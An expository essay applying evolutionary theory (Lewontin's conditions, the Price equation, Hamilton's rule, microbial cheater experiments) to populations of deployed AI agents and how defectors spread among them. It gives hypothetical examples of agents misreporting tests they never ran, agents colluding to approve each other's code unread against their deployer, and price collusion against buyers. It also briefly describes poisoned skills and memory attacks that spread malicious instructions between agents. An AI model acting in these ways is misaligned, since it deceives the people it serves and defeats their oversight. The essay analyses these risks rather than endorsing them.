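# Selection pressures on populations of deployed AI agents and the spread of defectors

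## How deployed AI agents come under selection

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the instructions, memory and software tools that let it work on a task with some autonomy. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals usually try several agents over time, keep and copy the ones that do well, and drop the others. The traits that get agents copied therefore become more common, including traits that nobody asked for. Biologists call this selection, and they have long studied when it spreads defectors, individuals that gain at the expense of their group. Defecting AI agents could also gain at the expense of their principals.

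Populations of deployed agents are already large. OpenAI reported in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) that Codex, its agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026. By mid-October, Codex and the related ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, according to *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

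In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that determine which characteristics of a system thrive and which disappear over time. They separate two processes that people easily confuse. They liken gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, to the growth of a single organism. They liken developers', consumers' and regulators' choices about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that decide whether an organism survives and reproduces. At the time, they thought gradient descent was by far the more salient pressure, but they expected replacement after deployment to matter more later. They also distinguish selection from competition, which can exist among agents that never change.

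### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard test for whether a population will evolve. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). In a 1985 version, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he applied the conditions trait by trait and called them necessary as well as sufficient. That version is more useful here because it can be applied to a single trait, such as a habit of cheating, without making claims about the rest of the agent.

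Selection does not require genes. Lewontin wrote that cultural inheritance would work just as well, because only the correlation between parent and offspring matters. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, in a booming market every agent product may gain users, while the one that people copy fastest takes a growing share. An agent's fitness, in this sense, is the expected number of copies that it, or one of its traits, leaves in the next round, however the copying happens. An agent that works badly but sells well is therefore fit, so fitness does not measure quality.

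Deployed agents vary, since two agents built on one model behave differently under different instructions. They have heredity, since files are copied more exactly than genomes. They also propagate unequally, since some products reach millions of users and others reach none. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in the wild would come to meet all three of these conditions for natural selection, and that selection would then favour selfish systems. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the three conditions in a simulated market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

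One experiment used twenty agents that ran the same model and differed only in their instructions. Over 25 rounds the agents solved arithmetic problems for pay. One market fined wrong answers and another charged for each token (word fragment) of output. A new agent replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. Its instructions were a reworded copy of those of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents about any of this. In a control condition, the experimenters randomly chose which two agents to remove each round and which agents to copy. An average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages survived to the end in the control. In the market that charged for output, where turnover was almost the same, an average of 1.3 survived, and in eight of ten runs every remaining agent descended from one founder. Present-day agents can therefore easily meet the three conditions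 for selection. The experiment is less informative about real markets, because its agents never met or traded and the experimenters set the whole selection rule.

### What gets copied

People copy the parts of an AI agent separately, each through its own channel, whereas a bacterium passes on its genome in one piece.

Training sets a model's **weights**, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it responds. A developer trains a model once and then runs as many identical instances as customers will pay for. Because these copies are identical, selection can act only between different models or versions. Developers also publish some models' weights, which anyone may then copy and alter. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository.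 IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, mostly versions that other developers had compressed or trained further. Only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own.

Models in the same family resembled one another, as heredity requires, but two models trained from the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would give the opposite result, since siblings are two steps apart and a child is only one step from its parent, so developers must be changing models in the same direction. For example, licences drifted towards more permissive terms, at times in violation of the parent model's licence. However, Laufer and colleagues compared descriptive data and documentation, so the extent to which models inherit behaviour is still a guess. Models certainly spread unequally. The share of downloads going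 to the most popular open models had been falling, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) records that it began to rise again in 2025.

**System prompts** are the standing instructions, in ordinary language, that an operator places ahead of a user's request. The operator can copy a prompt instantly and without error by pasting it. Variation enters when a person or a program rewrites the text, which takes seconds. Pilgrim and colleagues had a model do the rewriting and got 1,751 prompts from thirty runs. Rewriting may itself shift prompts in a particular direction. In their control condition, which had no selection, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, or a model asked to vary a prompt may tend to elaborate it. A change in a population of agents is therefore weak evidence of selection unless someone has run a control.

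**Surrounding code** connects the model to its tools and controls when and in what order it acts. Developers mostly copy it by installing a ready-made framework, which takes minutes and produces an exact copy, so every installation has the same flaws. OpenClaw, a framework from late 2025, had 240,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by early 2026, according to *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*. A star is a bookmark, so the number measures interest and is only a rough guide to how many copies exist. Unlike genes, code also lets a developer copy a component from one agent into an unrelated one.

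**Skill files** are short packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2 million, with 33,692 added on the busiest day, 7 April 2026. This channel has the best evidence on copying. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 public skills and found a near-copy for 66.8% of them. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two files had different authors. Exact copies are uncommon, and among skills that share a name, 97% of pairs differed somewhere. One author copied a 10,600-character spreadsheet skill, kept its workflow and added a passage that makes the agent also read that author's own background file.

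Zhu and colleagues point out that similar files are not always copies, since two people may write them independently. Near-copies can also differ in the one passage that matters, so heredity in this channel is strong for the file as a whole but uncertain for any given trait. In January 2026 attackers planted more than 1,200 malicious skills in the OpenClaw ecosystem. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 that carried the attackers' program, and most of the close relatives of those files had the same harmless text without the program.

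Skills also change quickly. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, tracked 84,200 skills through 750,898 recorded changes, excluding files with very few edits. In 83.1% of cases the next edit came within a week, though most skills stabilized after a handful of edits.

**Memory** is the store of notes, past conversations and documents that an agent can read back later. Agents do the copying themselves here, at the speed of conversation, when one writes to a shared store or sends a message and others take up the content. Hammond and colleagues describe several demonstrations. In one, researchers altered what a single agent treated as true, and the falsehood spread through group chats and persisted in the stores from which agents retrieve information. In another, a compromised agent forwarded malicious instructions to its partners, which forwarded them in turn. Forwarded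 text stays intact, but a claim may become slightly more biased each time an agent rewords it. Researchers staged these attacks, and nobody seems to have measured how much ordinary behaviour spreads this way among deployed agents. When it does, existing agents pick it up by imitation, without anyone replacing them.

### Who does the selecting

Developers decide which models to release and retire, and regulators can ban a model. Businesses choose which agents to extend from a trial to the whole firm. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Users also select agents when they install one product or abandon another. Skill marketplaces, which *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) surveys, turn users' reviews into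 rankings that influence what later users choose.

Other selectors are programs. An automated prompt optimiser such as PromptBreeder or EvoPrompt generates variants of a prompt, scores them and makes new variants from the best. A person chooses the scoring rule once, and the program chooses the prompts. Agents also select skills, deciding which to load from a library largely by their descriptions, and some authors write with that in mind. Huang and colleagues classed 9.4% of changes to skills as attempts to make the skill easier for agents to find. One author added keywords about visualisation to a design skill so that agents would use it more often. Such an edit raises the skill's fitness without improving its work. *SoK* (2026) describes how OpenClaw also encourages agents to write their own skills, which they run alongside those from the public registry.

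Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold even though humans make many of the decisions in this process, because the conditions don't specify why some variants leave more copies. They also hold regardless of how close AI is to evolving outside human control, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) dispute with the philosopher Maarten Boudry in *Reply to Boudry*.

More important for defectors, every selector acts on what it can observe. A business sees the bill and the finished work, a user sees the answer, and an agent choosing a skill may see a few lines of description. Public skills roughly fit this pattern. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 92.5% describe what they do, but only 35.2% include any step for checking the result. Automated scanners found fewer serious risks after only about 13% of 876 edits that developers made to improve security. Huang and colleagues suggest a milder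 explanation for the missing checks, that skill authors leave the agent and its user to handle failures, and both explanations may be true.

### Cooperators, defectors and principals

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Suppose that five coding agents share a file of known pitfalls. Writing an entry uses 2 units of an agent's computing budget, and each entry later saves all five agents, including the writer, 1 unit each. If every agent writes one entry, each saves 5 units and spends 2, for a net gain of 3. If one agent stops writing, it saves 4 units and spends nothing, while the other four each gain 4 − 2 = 2. The agent that stopped is a defector, because it takes the benefit and leaves the work to the others. The other four are cooperators, which spend their own resources to produce a benefit that others share.

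In general, suppose that writing an entry takes *c* units from the agent that writes it and yields *b* units in total, split evenly among *n* agents. The dilemma arises whenever *b*/*n* < *c* < *b*. Each agent is then better off by *c* − *b*/*n* (here 1 unit) if it doesn't write, whatever the others do, but if all five stop writing, each ends up with nothing instead of 3 units.

Whether defectors or cooperators spread depends on whether the company selects individual agents or whole teams. If it copies the agent with the highest score in the mixed team, it copies the defector, which earns 4 while each cooperator earns 2. If it compares whole teams, it chooses the team of five cooperators, which earns 15, over the mixed team, which earns 12. The Price equation, an identity from population genetics, expresses both effects on the same scale.

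The agent in the example defects against other agents. An agent can also defect against its principal, for example by claiming to have run tests that it never ran. An agent can do either without the other. A booking agent that floods a shared reservation system with requests defects against its peers, but it may get its principal the best table while slowing the system for everyone else's agents. Two agents assigned to review each other's code cooperate with each other if they save effort by approving it unread, but they defect against the company that deployed them, which is left with unreviewed code.

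Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation of this sort collusion, and list it as a separate failure from conflict. They discuss it mainly in markets and in safety schemes that use AI systems to check one another, and they count it among the threats to those schemes. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Yingtao Tian in which an optimising program wrote strategic guidance for two agents, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. Buyers would lose from this, while the sellers, who are the agents' principals, stand to profit. Agents can therefore work together against people without defecting against the people they serve.

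Selection depends on whom an agent cheats, because principals do much of the copying. Principals have good reason to drop an agent they catch cheating them, but they have little reason to drop one that cheats other people's agents, and may well order more copies of it.

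## How selection within and between groups decides whether defectors spread

In many populations, selection acts among individual agents and among teams at the same time, and whether defectors spread depends on which level of selection is stronger. The Price equation compares the two, and it is easiest to understand by starting with a population that has no lasting teams.

### One mixed population

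Suppose a very large population of agents splits into random teams of ten each round and then mixes again. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 10. A cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 5 units, which its whole team, including the cooperator, shares equally, so each member receives 0.5. A cooperator therefore ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units less fitness than a defector with the same nine teammates.

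The replicator equation turns this difference in fitness into a change in the population. A type's share grows in proportion to its fitness advantage over the average, as *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* explains. Let *x* be the cooperators' share of the population and *m* the mean fitness. The cooperators' share in the next round is *x* multiplied by their fitness and divided by *m*. Subtracting *x* and simplifying gives

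Δ*x* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (cooperators' fitness − defectors' fitness) / *m*

Theorists usually write the equation for continuous time and leave out *m*, which affects only the speed of change. If half the population cooperates, average fitness is 11.75 for cooperators and 12.25 for defectors, so Δ*x* = 0.25 × (−0.5) / 12, or about −0.010, a loss of about one percentage point for cooperators in a single round.

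The fitness difference is −0.5 for every value of *x*, so cooperators decline from any starting point. They fall from half of the population to a tenth in about 48 rounds. Mean fitness falls from 12 towards 10, although a population made up entirely of cooperators would have a mean fitness of 14. *First carrot, then stick* shows that defectors take over whenever a contribution is multiplied by less than the number of group members. Here the multiplier is 5 and the group has ten members.

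*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies the same equation to AI users, who can avoid AI, use it to complement their own work, or let it substitute for that work. When selection acts on individuals, everyone ends up substituting. In a separate simulation, populations that started with some complementers did worse at first than those that started with some substituters, but overtook them after 18 generations of learning.

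Defectors don't take over in every public-goods game. The result above assumes that each contribution adds the same amount, while *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) analyzes games in which the amount varies. If the first contributions are worth much more than later ones, a lone cooperator can end up better off by contributing, and cooperators and defectors may coexist. A shared file of known pitfalls could work this way, since the first few entries probably prevent the most common errors. If contributions become much more valuable as more agents contribute, either type can take over, depending on which is common at the start.

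The equation also leaves out chance. According to *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), random fluctuations in the shares scale as 1/√*N* in a population of *N* individuals, so they matter most in small populations. In a population of twenty agents, like those in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, cooperators could increase for a while by luck.

### From Wynne-Edwards to Price

Real animals don't mix this thoroughly, and biologists long disagreed about how much their groups matter. Darwin had suggested that groups compete as well as individuals. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that the group's interests prevail when they conflict with the individual's. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* points out that many such arguments considered only competition between groups and neglected the advantage that free-riders have inside each group. John Maynard Smith's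 "haystack model" of 1964 included both, and he concluded that group selection needs restrictive conditions, such as strictly separate groups. The same year, W. D. Hamilton showed how helping could spread among relatives. In 1966 George C. Williams argued that selection on individuals explained supposed group adaptations more simply, and most biologists came to see group selection as weak or unnecessary. George Price published a general equation for selection in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. Hamilton then used it to restate his own theory.

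### The Price equation

Give each agent a trait value *z*, which is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let *w* be its fitness. The average of *z* is then the cooperators' share, *x*. If copying is exact, their share in the next round is the average of *w* × *z* divided by *m*. Subtracting *x* leaves (average of *wz* − *mx*) / *m*. The part in brackets is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, a number that is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. So

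Δ*x* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *m*

If copies differ from their originals, the equation gains a second term, the average of *w* × Δ*z* divided by *m*, where Δ*z* is the difference between an agent and its copies. Biologists call this the transmission term. It would include any drift caused by rewriting prompts, as may have happened in the control runs of Pilgrim and colleagues. The example below assumes exact copying, so this term is zero.

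Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that this derivation requires no assumptions about biology. It only rearranges the definitions of fitness and of an average, so it holds for any population and any trait.

For a population divided into teams of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

Δ*x* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *m* + average over teams of Cov(*w*, *z*) / *m*

Here *W* is a team's average fitness and *Z* is its share of cooperators. The first term, between teams, is positive if teams with more cooperators leave more copies per member. The second term, within teams, compares each agent only with its own teammates, and it is negative if defectors do better than cooperators on the same team. Larger teams count for more in both terms.

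### Two teams of ten

Take two teams of ten agents, one with 8 cooperators and the other with 2, under the same rules as before.

In the first team, the 8 cooperators produce 40 units, so every member receives 4. Defectors have a fitness of 14 and cooperators 13. The team leaves 8 × 13 + 2 × 14 = 132 copies, of which 104 are cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78.8%.

In the second team, the 2 cooperators produce 10 units, so every member receives 1. Defectors have a fitness of 11 and cooperators 10. The team leaves 2 × 10 + 8 × 11 = 108 copies, of which 20 are cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 18.5%.

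The share of cooperators has fallen within both teams. Yet across the two teams combined, it has risen from 50% to 51.7% (124 of 240 copies), because the first team, which has most of the cooperators, now makes up 55% of the population. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and microbiologists have produced it with bacteria in the laboratory.

The Price equation separates the two effects. The teams' average fitnesses are 13.2 and 10.8, and their shares of cooperators are 0.8 and 0.2. The first team is 1.2 above the mean fitness of 12 and 0.3 above the mean share of 0.5, and the second is below both means by the same amounts, so the covariance between fitness and share is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives a between-team term of +0.030. The covariance within each team is −0.16, and dividing it by 12 gives a within-team term of −0.013. The two terms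 add up to +0.017, which is the increase in the share of cooperators from 50% to 51.7%.

A team's fitness here is the average number of copies its members leave. A company might also copy or delete whole teams. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) explain that biologists often distinguish the two cases because the first concerns how common cooperators become and the second concerns how common cooperative groups become.

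### The threshold

The result depends on how unevenly the cooperators are spread. If many teams of ten form at random from a large pool in which half the agents cooperate, most teams will have four, five or six cooperators. Teams then differ much less in fitness, and the between-team term shrinks to +0.008. More of the variation is inside teams, so the within-team term grows in size to −0.019. Cooperators decline by about 0.010, the same as the replicator equation gave for the mixed population.

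To find the point at which the two forces balance, let *r* be the fraction of all the variation in the trait that lies between teams, which leaves 1 − *r* within them. An extra cooperator adds 5 units to its team and costs 1, so selection between teams favours cooperators with a strength of 4. Selection within teams opposes them with a strength of 1, the gap between a cooperator and a defector in the same team. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) gives the general balance, in which each strength is multiplied by the fraction of variation it acts on. Cooperators increase if

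4*r* > 1 × (1 − *r*), which simplifies to 5*r* > 1, or *r* > 1/5

In the two unequal teams *r* is 0.36, so cooperators increase. In random teams of ten it is 0.10, so they decline.

The same *r* measures relatedness, which is how much more likely than chance an agent's partners are to share its trait. In the two-team example, the average cooperator belongs to a team in which 68% of members cooperate, and the average defector to one in which 32% do, so *r* is the difference, 0.36. The condition 5*r* > 1 is therefore Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, under which a costly trait spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

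Hamilton had families in mind, where relatedness comes from common descent. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* reprints an example that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave in 1955. A rare gene makes its carrier rescue a drowning child at a one-in-ten risk of dying. The carrier's own child has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so rescuing such children saves, on average, five copies of the gene for each one lost. The algebra doesn't require a family, though, so agents that share a model or a prompt could also be related in this sense.

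The *r* used here counts each agent among its own partners, because every agent belongs to its own team. That is why *r* is 0.10 rather than zero in random teams of ten. Some theorists count only the other nine members. A cooperator then loses a net 0.5 units and gives the others 4.5, the threshold becomes 1/9, and relatedness in random teams is zero. Both conventions give the same answer, and under both, selection can't favor cooperators in a dilemma of this type when teams form at random. With the convention used here, *r* is 1/*n* in random teams of *n* agents, so Hamilton's rule becomes *b*/*n* > *c*, which holds only if a contributor's own share of the benefit exceeds what it gives up.

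### Two ways of counting the same change

Kin selection is the explanation of helping by relatedness, and multilevel selection is the explanation by competition within and between groups. In this example they divide the same total differently:

| Part of the change in cooperators' share | Teams of 8 and 2 cooperators | Random teams |
|---|---|---|
| Between teams | +0.030 | +0.008 |
| Within teams | −0.013 | −0.019 |
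| Benefit × relatedness | +0.038 | +0.010 |
| Cost | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| Total, by either method | +0.017 | −0.010 |

The first row compares teams, and the second compares teammates. The next two rows ignore team boundaries and show how much an average cooperator gives up and how much more help it receives than an average defector. In the unequal teams, it gives up 1 and receives 1.8 more. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

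Gardner concludes from this equivalence that the two theories describe one process, and that biologists' long argument over them largely lacked substance. Most theorists seem to accept at least the mathematics. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Of those 68, 3 rejected the equivalence outright, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 14 accepted the mathematics but held that the two approaches explain different things, and 39 said that it depends on the formulation or the case. One author classified all the studies, so the exact split is uncertain, but few of them treat the mathematics as settling the debate.

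The best-known dissent is about Hamilton's rule itself. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued that the rule "almost never holds". They also attacked inclusive fitness theory, the general form of kin selection, which adds up an action's effects on everyone's fitness and weights each by relatedness. They argued that the theory works only if selection is weak, interactions are pairwise and additive, and the population has one of a few special structures. Even then, they said, it adds nothing, because it gives the same answer as an ordinary model of natural selection. They also argued that close relatedness in insect colonies results from colony life rather than causing it. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recounts that the paper was especially divisive because Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's theory.

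Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, which carried 137 signatures, that the theory needs none of those assumptions and that the critics had confused it with simplified models of particular cases. They defended the theory's record mainly with the example of sex allocation, how much parents invest in sons and in daughters, where it had explained up to 96% of the variation across species. Nowak and Allen restated the criticism in 2015. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) answered in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* They left the question of exact equivalence to theoreticians and argued that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insight into insect societies.

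*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that much of the disagreement comes from what *b* and *c* mean. Suppose that agents work in pairs with a relatedness of 0.2. An agent that helps loses 1 and gives its partner 3, and if both help, each gets a bonus of 1. Helpers increase once they make up more than a quarter of the population, because they then meet each other often enough for the bonus to make helping better than defecting. Yet Hamilton's rule seems to predict that they will decline if *b* is taken as 3 and *c* as 1, since *rb* is then only 0.6.

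Defenders of the rule define *b* and *c* differently, as slopes from a linear regression of fitness on an agent's own trait and its partner's. With those definitions, the rule always predicts the direction of selection correctly, but the slopes change as helpers become more common. van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, still argues that the rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction and that some group selection isn't kin selection.

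Both sides have a point. The general rule is correct, but someone who measures payoffs once and plugs them into the rule may get the wrong answer, particularly when agents' work is worth more together than separately. The dispute doesn't affect the two-team example, where benefits simply add up.

### What the terms say about causes

The between-team term can be positive even when competition between teams caused none of the change. Okasha and Otsuka show this in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, using Williams's example of a herd of deer. If fast deer survive better than slow ones, a herd with many fast deer will do better than a herd with few, and the between-group term will be positive. But each deer benefits only from its own speed, whichever herd it is in.

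The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose the two teams have 8 and 2 fast agents instead of cooperators, and that speed adds 1 to an agent's fitness but doesn't affect its teammates. The between-team term then accounts for 36% of the increase in fast agents, although team membership doesn't affect any agent's fitness. The between-group term can also be zero when groups do affect fitness, because individual and group effects can cancel out.

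Okasha and Otsuka conclude that the Price equation's terms can be interpreted causally only if one adds a causal model, which states explicit assumptions about what affects what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that they set aside hidden common causes for simplicity, and he prefers another way of inferring causes from the equation. Okasha also signed the 2011 reply to Nowak and colleagues, so one can be cautious about causal claims and still support inclusive fitness theory.

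The causal question is easier to test with AI agents than with deer, because an experimenter can put identical copies of one agent into different teams. A cooperator from the example would have a fitness of 13 in the first team and 10 in the second, while a fast agent would have 11 in both.

This limitation matters for applying the equation to organisations. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) adapts it to firms with human and AI members, with separate terms for selection between groups, among the humans in a group and among its AI agents, plus terms that link one kind's fitness to the other's performance. Harré chose the Price equation partly because it needs no causal assumptions. For the same reason, a firm that calculated these terms would still not know what would happen if it changed how it rewards teams.

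### One round at a time

The Price equation also can't predict the long run, because it describes the change over only one interval, given the fitnesses in that interval. In the two-team example, the forecasts came from the payoff rule, and the equation only split the resulting change into within-group and between-group parts.

Suppose the two teams stay separate and keep growing under the same rule, so that each member still receives five times its team's share of cooperators. The cooperators' overall share rises for eight rounds, to about 59%, then starts to fall, and after eighteen rounds it is below half. By the eighth round the first team contains 84% of all agents, which leaves little variation between teams for selection to act on. Cooperators within that team have dropped from 80% to 69%, and relatedness has fallen from 0.36 to 0.19, just below the threshold of 1/5. In the long run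 defectors take over, as they do in a mixed population.

Hamilton's rule was correct in every one of those rounds, but its prediction changed because relatedness changed. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* criticises both kin selection and multilevel selection for not explaining what keeps cooperators together. One way to use the equation despite this is to recalculate it as the population changes. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) does so in a simulation of people who share resources, recomputing the group and individual terms for each time interval. It counts imitators as descendants of the person they copied, so the method also works where nobody is replaced.

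Cooperators last only if something keeps renewing the differences between teams. Sorting cooperators into teams with other cooperators does this, and splitting successful teams into small new ones can too, because the new teams differ by chance. Mixing all the agents and forming new teams at random does not, because it immediately lowers relatedness to 0.10. A company that replaces all its teams with identical copies of its best one gets a single large gain from selection between teams, but the teams then no longer differ. If the company also copies its highest-scoring individual agents, any defectors in those teams will spread.

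## How cheaters spread in microbes, bodies and genomes

Biologists call defectors cheaters and have watched them spread in living populations. Microbes are convenient to study because they pass through many generations in a few days, and researchers can build two strains that differ in little except whether they cooperate. Depending on the conditions in these experiments, cooperators took over, the two types settled into a stable mix, or cheaters destroyed the whole population.

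### Bacteria that share a signal

Cooperators' share fell within each of the two teams in the example but rose overall. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the same reversal with two engineered strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers constantly make a small molecule that leaks out and switches on an antibiotic-resistance gene in any cell it enters. Cheaters have the resistance gene but don't make the molecule, so they grow well in the antibiotic only if producers are nearby.

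In each of 21 trials, the researchers grew twelve mixtures, ranging from no producers to all producers, in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Mixtures that started with more producers grew much larger (correlation 0.988), but cheaters outgrew producers within every mixture. Even so, when the researchers pooled the ten mixed cultures from each trial, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

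The researchers had chosen those mixtures, so they next tested whether chance alone could make groups different enough. They diluted a half-and-half mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells, let these multiply, added the antibiotic and pooled the results. The producers' overall share rose if the average number of founding cells was small enough. With two to three founding cells per well, five rounds of this raised the producers' share from 10% to more than 95%.

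Random grouping failed in the random teams of ten but worked here because each founding cell multiplied before the antibiotic arrived, so a producer's neighbours were largely its own descendants. With *n* founders, relatedness is about 1/*n*. For an average of 2.5 founders, it is about 0.5 across the wells that received any cells. A company could do something similar by building a team of ten from five copies each of two randomly chosen agents. Relatedness would be 1/2, well above the threshold of 1/5 in the earlier example. With two copies each of five agents, it would be exactly 1/5, and cooperators would neither gain nor lose.

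### Yeast that share sugar

Unlike the bacterial producers, which had no private advantage, baker's yeast has a slight one. It prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simple sugars near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producer captures only about 1% of the sugar it makes, and the rest drifts away to other cells.

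In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed a strain that makes the enzyme invertase with a cheater strain that doesn't. In most cases the two reached an equilibrium in which both survived. Gore made a stronger claim in MIT News' *The games microbes play*, saying that the starting shares made no difference. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather sit in the car while the other shovels, but shoveling alone is better than staying stuck.

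A simplified model shows how such a small private share can keep producers from dying out. Suppose each producer makes 1 unit of sugar, keeps a fraction *k* and releases the rest, which all cells share equally. If producers make up a share *x* of the population, a cheater gets (1 − *k*)*x* units of sugar and a producer gets *k* units more. Making the enzyme lowers a producer's growth by 0.02.

If growth is proportional to sugar, a producer that keeps 1% gains 0.01 and pays 0.02, whatever the others do, so producers die out. But extra sugar probably helps a starving cell more than a well-fed one. Suppose, then, that growth follows the square root of the sugar supply. The benefit of producing is now

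√(*k* + (1 − *k*)*x*) − √((1 − *k*)*x*)

With *k* = 0.01, this is 0.1 when producers are very rare, five times the cost, and 0.005 when nearly every cell produces, a quarter of the cost. It equals the cost when producers make up about 6% of the population, and selection pushes the population back to that point from either side. If producers kept 2% of their sugar, the balance would be at about 24%, and if they kept 5%, cheaters would die out.

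A stable mix of cheats and cooperators can be good for the group. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, used yeast experiments and a mathematical model to show that universal cooperation isn't always best. In the experiments, as Meadows (2010) recounts in *The Upside of Slackers*, a mix of the two types gave the biggest yield. One reason is that yeast uses sugar less efficiently when it has plenty. Likewise, agents that all add to a shared file may often write the same entries, so a company that removed every defector might pay for extra work that adds little.

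### When cheaters destroy the population

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* depends on cooperation to survive hunger. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of starving cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. Only a small minority turn into spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

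In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of such cheaters and normal cells through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth, and counted both types after each phase. Some cheaters stayed common and did little harm to the population as a whole, while others persisted only after a crash. Some died out and left the normal cells alive, and others drove the entire population to extinction. Selection favours cheaters for their immediate advantage, regardless of later harm to the population, so they can keep gaining on normal cells until too few remain for either type to form spores.

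Populations can also collapse without cheaters. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine spore-making strains from distant places. In most pairs at least one strain strongly harmed the other, and in a majority the harm went both ways and reduced the total number of spores, sometimes to zero. A failing team of AI agents therefore needn't contain a defector, because two competent agents might get in each other's way.

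Yeast populations can also collapse. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked both population size and the shares of producers and cheaters. They started four cultures with 5% to 50% producers and 1,000 to 10,000 cells per millilitre, then diluted them about 667-fold every day for five days. Depending on the starting mix, such populations either spiralled towards coexistence or collapsed. Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment* reports that a mixed population could persist with a high proportion of cheaters but was less able to withstand a sudden shock than one made up only of producers. A team of agents with many defectors might likewise perform well enough until its workload suddenly changed.

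The traits that protect a population from cheaters can differ from those that protect its cooperators. *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve despite challenges* compared normal producers with strains that made extra invertase and strains that captured sugar better. Extra invertase made the population's growth substantially more resilient to cheaters. Better sugar capture raised growth slightly but didn't significantly improve resilience.

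A collapse can also help cooperators. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. They found that the crash caused by cheaters could rescue cooperation if the compound was essential and the population was divided in space. When few cells remain, some of the surviving groups contain only producers by chance, and these can regrow. The crash thus has the same effect as the dilution used by Chuang and colleagues.

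Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science have since studied repeated bottlenecks, or drastic cuts in population size, in *Myxococcus*. AZoLifeSciences' *Cooperation's Fate* (2026) reports that these bottlenecks can change how cooperation evolves and persists. It quotes team member Jyotsna Kalathera, who considers bottlenecks one of the ideal ways to purge cheaters.

A principal might not want to rely on this kind of rescue. Nobody depends on the bacteria while they regrow, but a company whose agents failed together would lose their work until the agents were replaced.

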